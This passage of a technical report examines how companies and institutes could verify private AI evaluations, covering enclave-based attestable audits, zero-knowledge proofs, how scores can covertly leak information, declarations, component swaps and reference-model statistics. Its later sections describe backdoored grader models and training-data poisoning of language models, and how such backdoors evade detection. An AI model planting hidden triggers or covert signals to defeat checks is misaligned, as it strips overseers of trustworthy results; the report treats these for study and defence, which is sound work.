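Larger models will be harder to test this way. Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing past trillions of parameters (individual weights), so future tests will need clusters of protected chips. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of communications between clustered chips could leak information about the model. For now, according to the 2026 paper, legal agreements and code review are the main source of delay.

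### Attestable audits and what they cost

The pilots produced results for the participants. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a system that also gives everyone else a record they can check. An auditor first agrees the test's code and data with a regulator. The auditor and the developer then send their encrypted material to an enclave, which runs the test and outputs a single overall result. The enclave signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the statement in a public log. Users can later receive a signed statement with each answer, confirming that it came from the model with that score.

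This would stop a developer from swapping models after the test, and an auditor from changing the test after the regulator had approved it. But the regulator, who has seen the code and the data, would still have to vouch that the test was any good.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's enclaves with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The enclaves ran on ordinary processors, while such models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the researchers also took measurements on a GPU and on the same ordinary processors without an enclave.

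| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's summary lists the cost of running the test in the enclave as 2.2 times the cost on ordinary processors and 21.7 times the cost on a GPU. The second figure is consistent with a comparison between the GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the listed prices give a ratio of about 48. Even so, if a model wrote 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the test would cost only $29 in the enclave, compared with 60 cents on the GPU. The delay would be more of a nuisance, because the test would take a little over three days in the enclave and 41 minutes on the GPU.

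Most of this gap comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a finished system using protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5 percent for the H100 but don't report their own measurement. The overhead for a large evaluation therefore remains uncertain, though it is probably far below the Cambridge figures.

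*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) called enclaves the most promising way to keep such material private, but said it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. A few months later, the Cambridge prototype showed that they could, although the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the 16 used on the GPU.

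The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the model on the GPU. The researchers attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. Their system can certify that a small model is a compressed version of a particular large one, so they suggest that auditing the small model is a valid approximation of auditing the large one. That may be acceptable for a rough comparison, but if a rule blocked the release of any model that scored above 55 percent, the compressed model would pass even though the model the company intended to sell would fail.

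### Zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves require the parties to trust a chip and its manufacturer, while zero-knowledge proofs replace most of that trust with mathematics. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies these proofs to the case where a company claims a score for a private model on a public benchmark.

The model is a function $f$ with secret weights $W$. For each question $x$, the company publishes the answer $y = f(x, W)$, the hash $H(W)$ and a short proof that weights with this hash give the answer $y$ to $x$. Anyone can check the proof without learning $W$. The same hash appears with every answer, so the company can't secretly use a different model for each question. A customer who later doubts an answer can ask the company to prove that it came from the model with the published score.

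To make a proof, the company converts the model into a "circuit", a long list of arithmetic conditions that the calculation must satisfy. A setup step then produces a large proving key, which the company keeps, and a small verification key, which it publishes. The company can use the proving key to show that it knows values satisfying every condition, without revealing the secret values. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of conditions.

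That number is very large even for a tiny language model. South and colleagues tested a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. The Llama model in the Cambridge tests had about 32,000 times as many. The nanoGPT circuit had 9.4 million conditions, and its proving key took up 219 gigabytes. Each proof took about 46 minutes to make and 2.7 seconds to check. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it produces, so for 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, making the proofs one after another would take 16 days. The company could make them in parallel, and it could give its answers immediately and supply the proofs later.

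These figures date from 2024 and come from a system designed for almost any kind of model, so they are a poor guide to the computing resources a specialised system would need today. But in 2025, Tlaie and Farrell were still unsure whether such proofs would work for the most advanced language models, and Schnabl and colleagues described the method as orders of magnitude slower.

The biology test has a more basic difficulty. A proof hides secrets from the people who check it, but whoever makes it needs both the model's weights and the questions. In the system that South and colleagues built, the model owner makes the proof, so the institute would have to give the company its questions. In principle, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, could hide the model from the institute and the questions from the company, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for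 modern language models.

Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for proving facts about the questions alone. South and colleagues suggest that the owner of a private benchmark could publish a hash of the file and then prove separate statements about the file that matches it. Without needing the company's model, the institute could prove, for example, that its file contains exactly 500 questions, that no two are identical, and that the correct answer is "A" about as often as "B". South and colleagues only sketch this idea, and it works only for properties that a computer can calculate. The institute could prove that every question is about biology only if both sides agreed to accept the output of a particular classifier.

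### How much can a result reveal?

Enclaves and proofs both end by releasing a result, and a dishonest evaluator can use it to get information out. The number of possible results puts a ceiling on how much. Suppose a test has 200 items. If the evaluator learns whether the model got each one right, there are $2^{200}$ possible results, and the report can carry up to 200 bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. If the evaluator learns only how many answers were correct, there are 201 possible results, from 0 to 200, and the report can carry at most

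$$\log_2 201 \approx 7.7 \text{ bits.}$$

A report that gives only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit of information, but that is enough to answer one yes-or-no question for a spy, such as whether a model recognises a certain camouflage pattern.

An honest count usually reveals little about any particular item, but hidden scoring code can use the same 7.7 bits to reveal far more about chosen items. In the vehicle test, the code could give the five images of camouflaged tanks the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and add up the values of those that the model recognises. A total of 13 would mean that it recognised the first, third and fourth images, since $1 + 4 + 8 = 13$. The code could then add 120 and report "133 correct out of 200", which looks like an ordinary score.

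An evaluator could still find out how a model did on the five tanks even if both sides could read the code that adds up the results, that code counted every item as zero or one, and the hidden grading code received only one item at a time. With these defences, the tanks could change the count by at most five. But the evaluator could make the other 195 pictures so easy that any competent model would identify them all. A count of 198 would then mean that the model had recognised three of the five tanks. The evaluator could also run the test twice, leaving out one image the second time, and compare the counts.

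Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy for the results of remote evaluations, which adds random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any single item. If each item is worth one point, a standard choice is to add noise to the count from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, whether the model recognised a given tank changes the probability of any reported count by a factor of at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. An evaluator who began with even odds on whether the model recognised that tank could become at most 62 percent sure. The noise would typically shift the count by about three items, or 1.4 percentage points on a 200-item test, which could matter near a threshold. Repeated runs weaken the protection, so the parties would need to limit their number.

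The 2026 pilot had no comparable limit on what the evaluator learned. AVERI's staff had to grade the model's responses, so they received the full text, which is about 8,000 bits for a 1,000-character response in ordinary text encoding. If AVERI had asked a question with a hidden purpose, it would have received a complete answer, though it had no evident reason to ask one. With a less trusted evaluator, the parties might prefer to have a second model grade the responses inside the enclave, but they would then have to consider whether that model graded them properly.

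Restricting the output also limits what the checker can find out. South and colleagues point out that a company could prove its overall accuracy while keeping individual answers private. They give the example of a facial recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better performance on white and male faces. Only someone with the individual results could discover this. Similarly, a company that insists on a pass-or-fail result to prevent spying gives up the evidence it would need to show that the institute had marked correct answers wrong because of a bad answer key.

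The Cambridge prototype is a small example of how much an attested score can leave out. The model in the enclave scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, or 57.4 percent excluding responses that the scoring program couldn't interpret, which implies that about a tenth of all responses were excluded. The enclave would have produced a valid signature for either score. South and colleagues say that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Someone reading the public log could confirm which model, code and data produced the 51.4 percent, but would have to look at how the scorer treated actual responses to learn that some of the lost marks came from formatting.

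## How can hidden code and data be tested against a written declaration?

A checker who can't read an evaluation can still run it, in whole or in part, and compare the results with what the evaluator declared. This works only if the declaration is specific. If the institute declares that its biology test "assesses biological risk", no result could contradict it, because almost any question about living things fits that description. If the institute instead declares that the test has 500 five-option questions on why virology experiments fail, and that it will report only the number of correct answers, a question about tanks or an extra number in the report would violate the declaration.

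### What a declaration has to fix

The declaration needs at least five entries. For the biology test, they might look like this:

| Entry | Too vague to contradict | Definite enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Property measured | "Biological risk" | Ability to find the fault in a failed virology experiment, excluding recall of textbook facts |
| Items | "Questions by experts" | 500 questions in English, at most 300 words each, with five options, written in 2026 by working virologists |
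| Scoring rule | "Graded for accuracy" | One point if the chosen letter matches the key, otherwise none |
| Permitted outputs | "A summary of the results" | The number of points and the number of refusals, released once, and nothing else |
| Behaviour on known inputs | None | The answer key scores 500, a blank sheet scores 0, and random guessing almost always scores between 75 and 125 |

A checker can test the last entry in minutes, without using an AI model. Random guessing should score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the scoring program gives a blank sheet 12 points, the evaluator has broken the declaration. These tests can't find mistakes in the answer key, because the program scores every answer against that same key.

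Current reporting standards together supply most of the entries for a written declaration, although they were written for other purposes. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) goes further and proposes that regulators require AI developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts.

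One of these assumptions is that a model can't do the dangerous thing unless it can pass the test. If a model could fail all 500 virology questions and still help someone build a weapon, perhaps by finding someone else's working protocol, its low score would be misleading. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many such assumptions. The entry for the property is therefore mostly a matter for expert debate, and the checks in this section can't settle it.

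The entries for items and scoring are easier to test. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to describe the kinds of questions, the languages and the date of creation, and to provide the formula or code that computes the score. If a second model grades the answers, evaluators should give its version and exact instructions. When the questions are too dangerous to publish, the ministry suggests describing how experts wrote and validated them, perhaps with made-up examples. A dishonest evaluator would make up innocent examples, so opening a few committed questions at random is better evidence.

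*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful structure for these entries. It separates an evaluation into its target, the task, the tested system, the inputs, the grading and the measurement. It also distinguishes a criterion, such as correctness, from a metric, the formula that turns judgements into a number. A declaration has to specify both, because otherwise an evaluator could honestly declare that it grades for correctness and still weight the questions however it liked.

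The declaration also must not change once testing starts. The International Network recommends recording the exact version of the code, and describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start working with the model. If the institute also gives the company a cryptographic commitment to its declaration, it can't quietly rewrite the declaration after seeing the score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft of voluntary guidelines that also cover setting objectives, running tests and reporting results.

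These standards mostly assume that the evaluator wants to inform its readers. ISED asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which a spy would not do. Its default is to share as much as possible, while a declaration for a meta-evaluation must also promise that the evaluation will reveal nothing outside a short list. Barnett and Thiergart do consider a developer with something to gain from defending its own model, but they don't discuss an evaluator with a hidden purpose.

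The difference also affects how a checker should treat missing information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public system that gathers test results and their documentation into standard records with 28 fields. It leaves commitments made before the test to separate preregistration systems. Evaluators may leave fields blank, and the system shows the gaps but doesn't penalize them. That leniency is sensible if the aim is to get busy researchers to take part. In a meta-evaluation, a blank should count as a failure, because a dishonest evaluator would leave out whatever might expose it.

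An evaluator who completed all five entries would be doing much more than most evaluators do now. Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation that the system looks for. The system draws on existing databases, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere.

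### Swapping hidden parts for open ones

If the declaration is definite, the checker can try a component swap, the fourth approach that Harack and colleagues list. The checker replaces the private code or the private data, at random, with an open equivalent that several parties have developed together. If the results differ sharply from what the declaration predicts, something is probably wrong with the declaration. Harack and colleagues only sketch the idea and say it would need a very tight specification.

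The specification matters because the open code must be able to read the private questions, and the private code must be able to read the open ones. The International Network already advises evaluators to build their tests from interchangeable modules, for ordinary engineering reasons, and frameworks such as Inspect support this.

As an invented example, suppose the company and the institute agree on an open version of the biology test. It has 500 public questions in the declared format, and public code that follows the declared rules. One model takes the test four times in an enclave, with these results:

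| | Open questions | Private questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 62% | 58% |
| Private code | 61% | 38% |

The fully private test gives 38 percent. If the checker had replaced only the questions, the score would have risen to 61 percent, but that might mean only that the institute's questions are harder, which the declaration allows. Replacing only the code would have raised the score to 58 percent, but the institute's code might be stricter about all answers, perhaps because it allows less time. Neither swap alone would show that the code treats the private questions differently from others.

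The four runs together rule out both of these explanations. On the open questions, using the private code lowers the score by only one point, so the code isn't much stricter in general. With the open code, using the private questions lowers the score by four points, so they aren't much harder. If these two effects simply added up, the fully private test would score $62-1-4=57$ percent. Statisticians call the difference between this and the actual score an interaction:

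$$(38-58)-(61-62)=-19\text{ points}.$$

This is equivalent to 95 of the 500 questions.

Some of the gap could be due to chance. If we treat the four runs as independent, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38+0.61\times0.39+0.58\times0.42+0.38\times0.62}{500}}\approx0.044,$$

or 4.4 points. The gap is more than four times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

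The runs aren't independent, because each set of questions appears in two of them. If the enclave compared the results question by question, the checker could usually get a more precise answer. Suppose the private code turned 110 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones on the private questions, and that the figures on the open questions were 15 and 10. The scores would be the same as in the table, but the standard error would fall to about 2.2 points.

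Related questions could also make the uncertainty larger. If the institute wrote ten questions about each of 50 experiments, questions about the same experiment would probably be similar in difficulty, so the 500 answers would provide less evidence than answers to 500 unrelated questions. CAISI recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can account for such grouping. It illustrated them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases these statistical models quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

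### Ruling out innocent explanations

The interaction shows that the score is low only when the private code is used with the private questions. The checker would see this if the code recognised the institute's questions and marked right answers wrong, perhaps to make a favoured model look harmless. But several ordinary faults would produce the same table.

The private questions might prompt the model to explain itself before giving the letter of its chosen option, while the private code looks for the letter only at the start of the answer. On shorter public questions, the model might give the letter immediately. To test this, the checker could have the enclave count the answers that the code couldn't read, provided the declaration permits this extra output. If there were 90 in the fully private run and almost none in the others, this fault would account for most of the 95 missing points.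 The institute could then fix the fault, commit to the new version and run the test again.

The institute's code might also introduce each question as part of a weapons test, which could make the model refuse sensitive private questions but not harmless public ones. The declared refusal count would show this. Or the code might cut off long answers, which would matter only if the private questions need more reasoning than the public ones. The checker can raise the limit and see whether the score rises.

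The problem may lie in how the model was served. The International Network warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded form, for example because of compression or a software fault. If this happened only during the fully private run, the score would fall for reasons unrelated to the questions. An enclave can confirm that every run used the same model file, and the checker can repeat the four runs in random order.

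The 38 percent could also be right and the 58 percent wrong. If the test uses written answers instead of letter choices, an open grader designed for public questions might accept poor answers to the institute's more specialised questions. The private code would then look unfair even though it was grading properly. To find out, someone with permission to see the answers would have to read a sample of those on which the two graders disagreed.

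Swapping smaller parts can greatly shorten the search. The checker keeps the answers from the fully private run inside the enclave and regrades them with the open scoring code. The model doesn't run again, so any change must come from the scoring. If the score rises to about 57 percent, the fault is in how the private code grades answers. If it stays near 38 percent, the fault is probably earlier, in how that code presents questions or collects answers.

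The parties should expect some disagreement even between honest programs. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measurement of the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold. That threshold does not account for chance, and measurements reported by more than one organisation are a small and perhaps unusual part of the record. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat every difference between private and open code as suspicious. The interaction between code and questions is more informative, because a general difference in settings should usually affect both sets of questions.

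Comparing scores this way works less well near the top or bottom of the scale. If the open questions were so easy that the model scored 99 percent with any code, they would hardly reveal a strict grader. The open questions should therefore be about as difficult as the private ones. The parties should also agree beforehand how large a gap will trigger a closer look. Otherwise the institute could explain away results it disliked, and the company could complain whatever the result.

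### What a dishonest evaluator could still hide

An evaluator who expects these swaps could make its code equally harsh on all questions. In the example, the private code would then score about 41 percent on the open questions, and the interaction would almost vanish. But the code would also reject right answers to public questions, which anyone could check, so the evaluator would probably be worse off.

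A dishonest evaluator would be harder to catch if it used honest code and dishonest data. Like the dishonest buyer described earlier, it could collect questions that this particular model gets wrong. The private and open code might then both give 38 percent on them, so there would be no interaction, and the evaluator could say that its questions were hard.

Small manipulations are also hard to detect. With a standard error of 4.4 points, the checker would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true interaction of about 12 points, or roughly 60 questions, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a one-point interaction equally reliably would take about 75,000 questions in each run. More questions wouldn't help with the five camouflage pictures in the vehicle test, because the code can grade them correctly and leave no anomaly.

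Some swaps don't depend on statistics. The previous section described scoring code that used a total of 133 out of 200 to encode which tanks a model had recognised. A checker could give the same 200 grades to an open program that adds them up. The two totals should match exactly, and a single mismatch would show the private code was doing something else. But if an open program can do the adding, there is little reason to let the institute supply a private one.

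Swaps also give away information. A checker who can put its own questions to the private code can learn how the institute grades answers. The open code handles the institute's secret questions, so the institute must be sure the code won't leak them. Restricting code to approved operations, as in the enclave pilots, would help, but the parties would still need to agree on the number and content of the swaps.

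### Why no test can be complete

No general tool can correctly determine, for every piece of private code, whether it has a hidden purpose. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns what programs do, regardless of how they are written. If some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no procedure can always tell whether a program has it.

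No tool can always tell whether an evaluation would ever send out the company's secrets. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program ever finishes, because someone could write an evaluation that runs that program first and sends out the secrets only if it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for all programs, whether they finish.

The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. It also doesn't apply if the parties put fixed limits on the program's running time and input size, because a checker could in principle try every input. In practice there are far too many inputs to try. A 1,000-character question made only of letters and spaces has about $10^{1431}$ possible forms. If hidden code behaved badly on just one of them, random testing would almost certainly miss it.

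Reading the code would help, but it might not be enough. An evaluator could store only the hash of a special question and have the program compare it with the hash of each question it receives. A reader could see that some question would get special treatment, but usually not which one.

When another AI model grades the answers, there may be no suspicious instruction to read. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can add a backdoor. This hidden mechanism lets the holder of a secret key change the output by slightly altering the input. A grader that sorts answers into right and wrong is a classifier, so its trainer could add one.

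Goldwasser and colleagues' more general result applies to any classifier. Someone without the key who can only put inputs to the original and the altered version can't feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the person has realistic computing power. Their stronger result is that even someone who can also inspect the entire model and its training data can't feasibly tell whether it has a backdoor. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and they prove it only for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. They don't prove it for the large language models that usually serve as graders.

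Component swaps are still useful despite these results. The institute could put the secret signal into the wording of any question whose grade it wanted to control. Testing the grader on a checker's own questions would miss the backdoor, because those questions wouldn't contain the signal. But a component swap runs the grader on the institute's real questions, including any signals. If the institute used the backdoor to deny credit on 95 questions, the checker would see the same 19-point gap as before. If it did so on five questions, the effect would probably be too small to distinguish from noise.

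Some backdoors are also limited in how well they can be hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who poison a model's training data by adding examples with labels they choose. This can install a secret rule only if the training procedure can learn the rule from labelled examples. An investigator with as many examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the investigator to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters support this.

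But the investigator needs full access to the model and a supply of examples that do and don't trigger the backdoor. Someone checking a secret grader would normally have neither. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover attackers who change the model's weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training, and Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result relies on tampering of that kind. It is safer to refuse private graders where possible.

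### Restricting the format

The parties can avoid much of this difficulty by refusing arbitrary private code. The institute would supply only a table of questions, answer options and the letter of each correct option. Public software would present the questions, compare the model's answers with the correct letters and count the points. Experts could inspect the software once, and an enclave could confirm that it had run unchanged. Rice's theorem would no longer be an obstacle, because the secret material wouldn't be a program. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest strict, modular coding practices to make private evaluations less complex.

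If the institute had a good reason to use some private code, the parties could require it to be written in a limited programming language in which every program must finish and can return only a declared type of result. This would make automatic checks much easier, but the code could still give certain questions unfair weight.

A table of questions can still serve a hidden purpose. It could include the camouflage pictures, or questions chosen to make one model fail. Restricting the format removes places where an evaluator could hide dishonest code, so the checker mainly has to examine the content of the questions and how the evaluator chose them.

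However, many important tests don't fit into such a table. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model knows why a virology experiment failed, but not whether it would notice the failure while guiding a novice through three weeks of laboratory work. The International Network's guidance on automated tests excludes studies of how much a model helps people, tests of AI agents that use tools over long tasks, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. These tests may matter most for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

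Multiple-choice questions also make the results harder to interpret. A model that knew none of the answers would score about 20 percent on five-option questions by guessing. If it knew half and guessed the rest, it would score about 60 percent. More options would reduce the effect of guessing, but the test would still measure whether a model can recognise a correct answer, which may be easier than producing one.

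The International Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to measure. A format designed for easy checking would increase this pressure. The company might get excellent evidence that the test did exactly what the institute declared, even though the institute had chosen a less useful test because a more realistic one was too hard to check.

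A compromise would be to allow written answers but require a public grading model with public instructions. The institute would keep secret only the questions and a list of facts that each answer must contain. The list would have to be short and plain, because if the institute could write whole paragraphs of guidance for the grader, it could add an instruction to reject certain answers, and the secret text would again work much like a program. The International Network advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and this scheme would need that check too. Publishing the grader would also let model owners practise against it.

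How much realism the parties should give up in a test depends on whom they fear. Two rival states would probably benefit from accepting a cruder biology test if it left less room for espionage. A company that broadly trusts its national institute would gain less from this and might prefer a realistic test with private code, if someone it trusts can read the code.

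## What can reference models and statistics reveal about a hidden test?

Even if the institute supplies only a table of questions and answers, the company has reason to worry about which questions the institute chose. A checker can learn something about those questions without reading them by giving the hidden test to reference models, whose relevant properties the parties already know. If the biology test measures virology, a model with knowledge of virology should score higher than a similar model without it.

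*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls a table of these results a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each cell records how one model did on one question, so ten models and 500 questions give 5,000 cells. The institute might show the checker only the ten models' total scores, or it might show every cell, which allows finer checks but reveals more about the test.

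### Models with and without the skill

A new French exam should separate people who speak French from people who don't. Checking that it does is called a known-groups test. With AI models, the groups can be unusually well matched, because a developer can take two copies of the same model and change one skill in one of them, either by training it further on a subject such as virology or by "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Researchers already use WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to measure how well unlearning works. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes WMDP as a guide for methods that suppress dangerous capabilities.

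Suppose an ordinary model scores 60 percent on the institute's five-option questions. A copy that has lost its virology should score about 20 percent, by guessing, but it scores 45 percent. If the copy still gets 60 percent on questions that need no virology and 20 percent on the others, the share $h$ of questions that need no virology satisfies

$$60h + 20(1-h) = 45,$$

so $h = 0.625$. More than 300 of the 500 questions would then be testing something other than virology.

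The unlearning might also have failed. The checker can look for this by giving both copies an open virology test. If the altered copy's score falls to about 20 percent, failed unlearning becomes a less likely explanation. Both copies should also do equally well at physics. Otherwise the unlearning may have damaged the altered copy's general ability, and a low score on the hidden test would be poor evidence that the test measures virology.

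A reference "model" can be as simple as a program that always gives the same answer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tried this on R-Judge, a public benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. About 52.7 percent of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time. Its F1 is

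$$\frac{2\times 0.527}{1+0.527} \approx 0.690.$$

That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Scoring by the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records gives the program only 0.5. A checker could run this test on a private evaluation and would need only one total.

Reference models can also expose a test that an evaluator has tailored against one model. The dishonest buyer in the earlier example used only the 500 questions that a seller's model got wrong. Another model that also scored 95 percent on the full pool would get about 95 percent of those 500 right if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's. Models share many mistakes, so it would probably do worse. Still, if the seller's model scored zero and several models of similar ability scored 70 percent, the buyer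 would need to explain the gap.

These checks depend on knowing what the reference models can do. That is easy for a program that always answers "unsafe" and fairly easy for a matched pair. It is much harder if the declared property is "would help a novice build a biological weapon", because nobody has a set of models known to have that property and another known to lack it.

### Agreement with other tests

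Most properties come in degrees, so a checker will usually want to compare a range of models. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two requirements for such comparisons. A test should agree with other tests of the same property (convergent evidence) and agree less with tests of different properties (discriminant evidence). The usual measure of agreement is correlation, which is 1 if two tests agree perfectly, 0 if their results are unrelated, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

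Campbell and Fiske also recommended measuring each property by several methods. The institute's multiple-choice virology test should correlate more strongly with an open virology test that uses written answers than with an open multiple-choice chemistry test. If it correlates more strongly with the chemistry test, it may mostly measure skill at multiple-choice questions.

Public benchmarks seldom come with evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They narrowed 46,114 articles by keyword and AI screening, then had 29 experts make the final selection and answer a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. They found that 78.2 percent of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct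 validity, 35.2 percent compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the overall pattern probably holds.

When researchers make these comparisons, they often find that a benchmark tracks something other than its declared subject. Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability and combined the results into one capability score, which accounted for about 70 percent of the variation between the models. They then compared how this score and various safety benchmarks ranked the models. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Around half of the safety benchmarks were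 strongly correlated with capability, so a developer could report progress on "safety" just by training a larger model.

The other half showed no such tie. A measure of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, had a correlation of −0.67 with capability, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues also found that the scoring rule can determine what a benchmark measures. They compared two common rules for grading how well a model knows the limits of its knowledge. On the same general-knowledge questions, scores under the two rules had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy. This is another reason for a declaration to specify the scoring formula.

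In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach on a larger scale, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks by declared subject and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that tests of "reasoning" often agreed with tests of "knowledge" as closely as with other tests of "reasoning". In some cases, agreement depended more on a shared format than on a shared subject.

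One of their examples is BBQ, which developers use to measure social bias. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had found part of the reason two years earlier. Some BBQ questions contain enough information to settle the answer, so a model mainly has to read carefully. Scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, compared with −0.37 for questions that leave the answer open. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

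A similar mismatch appears in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK institute. They found that three underlying factors explained 77 percent of the variation in models' results on eight safety benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, grouped with TruthfulQA instead of the main refusal benchmarks. A checker who saw this in a private test would know to look for a cause, but not whether it lay in the questions or the grader.

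For the biology test, the main difficulty is that nearly all capability tests agree with one another. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size is such a strong influence that the "abilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores often turn out to be stand-ins for size. Suppose the hidden test has a correlation of 0.8 with an open virology test, and each of them has a correlation of 0.85 with general capability. The correlation that remains after adjusting for capability is

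$$\frac{0.8-0.85^2}{1-0.85^2}\approx 0.28.$$

So the 0.8 comes mostly from better models doing better at both. Declarations should predict both the raw figure and this adjusted one.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, either. Two tests of "reasoning" may use different but reasonable definitions of it. Or the open test may be faulty, for example because of contamination, in which case a sound private test would give different results. Desai and colleagues note that few, if any, benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as a standard, so they compared each one with a group of benchmarks.

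### How many reference models are enough?

With ten reference models, even a high correlation excludes very little. The standard way to put an interval around a correlation $r$ from $n$ models is to convert it to

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and convert both ends back. For $r=0.8$ and $n=10$, $z$ is 1.10 and the margin is 0.74. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.95.

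In the *Safetywashing* data, pairs of general-ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675. The hidden test could therefore be an ordinary general-knowledge quiz and still produce the company's result. With 50 models, the interval would shrink to 0.67–0.88, which only just includes that average.

Wang and colleagues show how correlations across a small group of models can mislead. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A checker who relies on correlations across seven reference models could easily accuse an honest evaluator or clear a dishonest one.

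Related models add less information than their number suggests. Three versions of the same company's model share much of their training data and design, so they tend to make the same mistakes. For averages, statisticians estimate the effective number of independent models as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of models in each family and $\rho$ is how similar members of a family are, from 0 to 1. Thirty models in families of three, with $\rho=0.6$, count as about 14. The formula is only a rough guide for correlations, but it would widen the interval around 0.8 from 0.62–0.90 to about 0.46–0.94.

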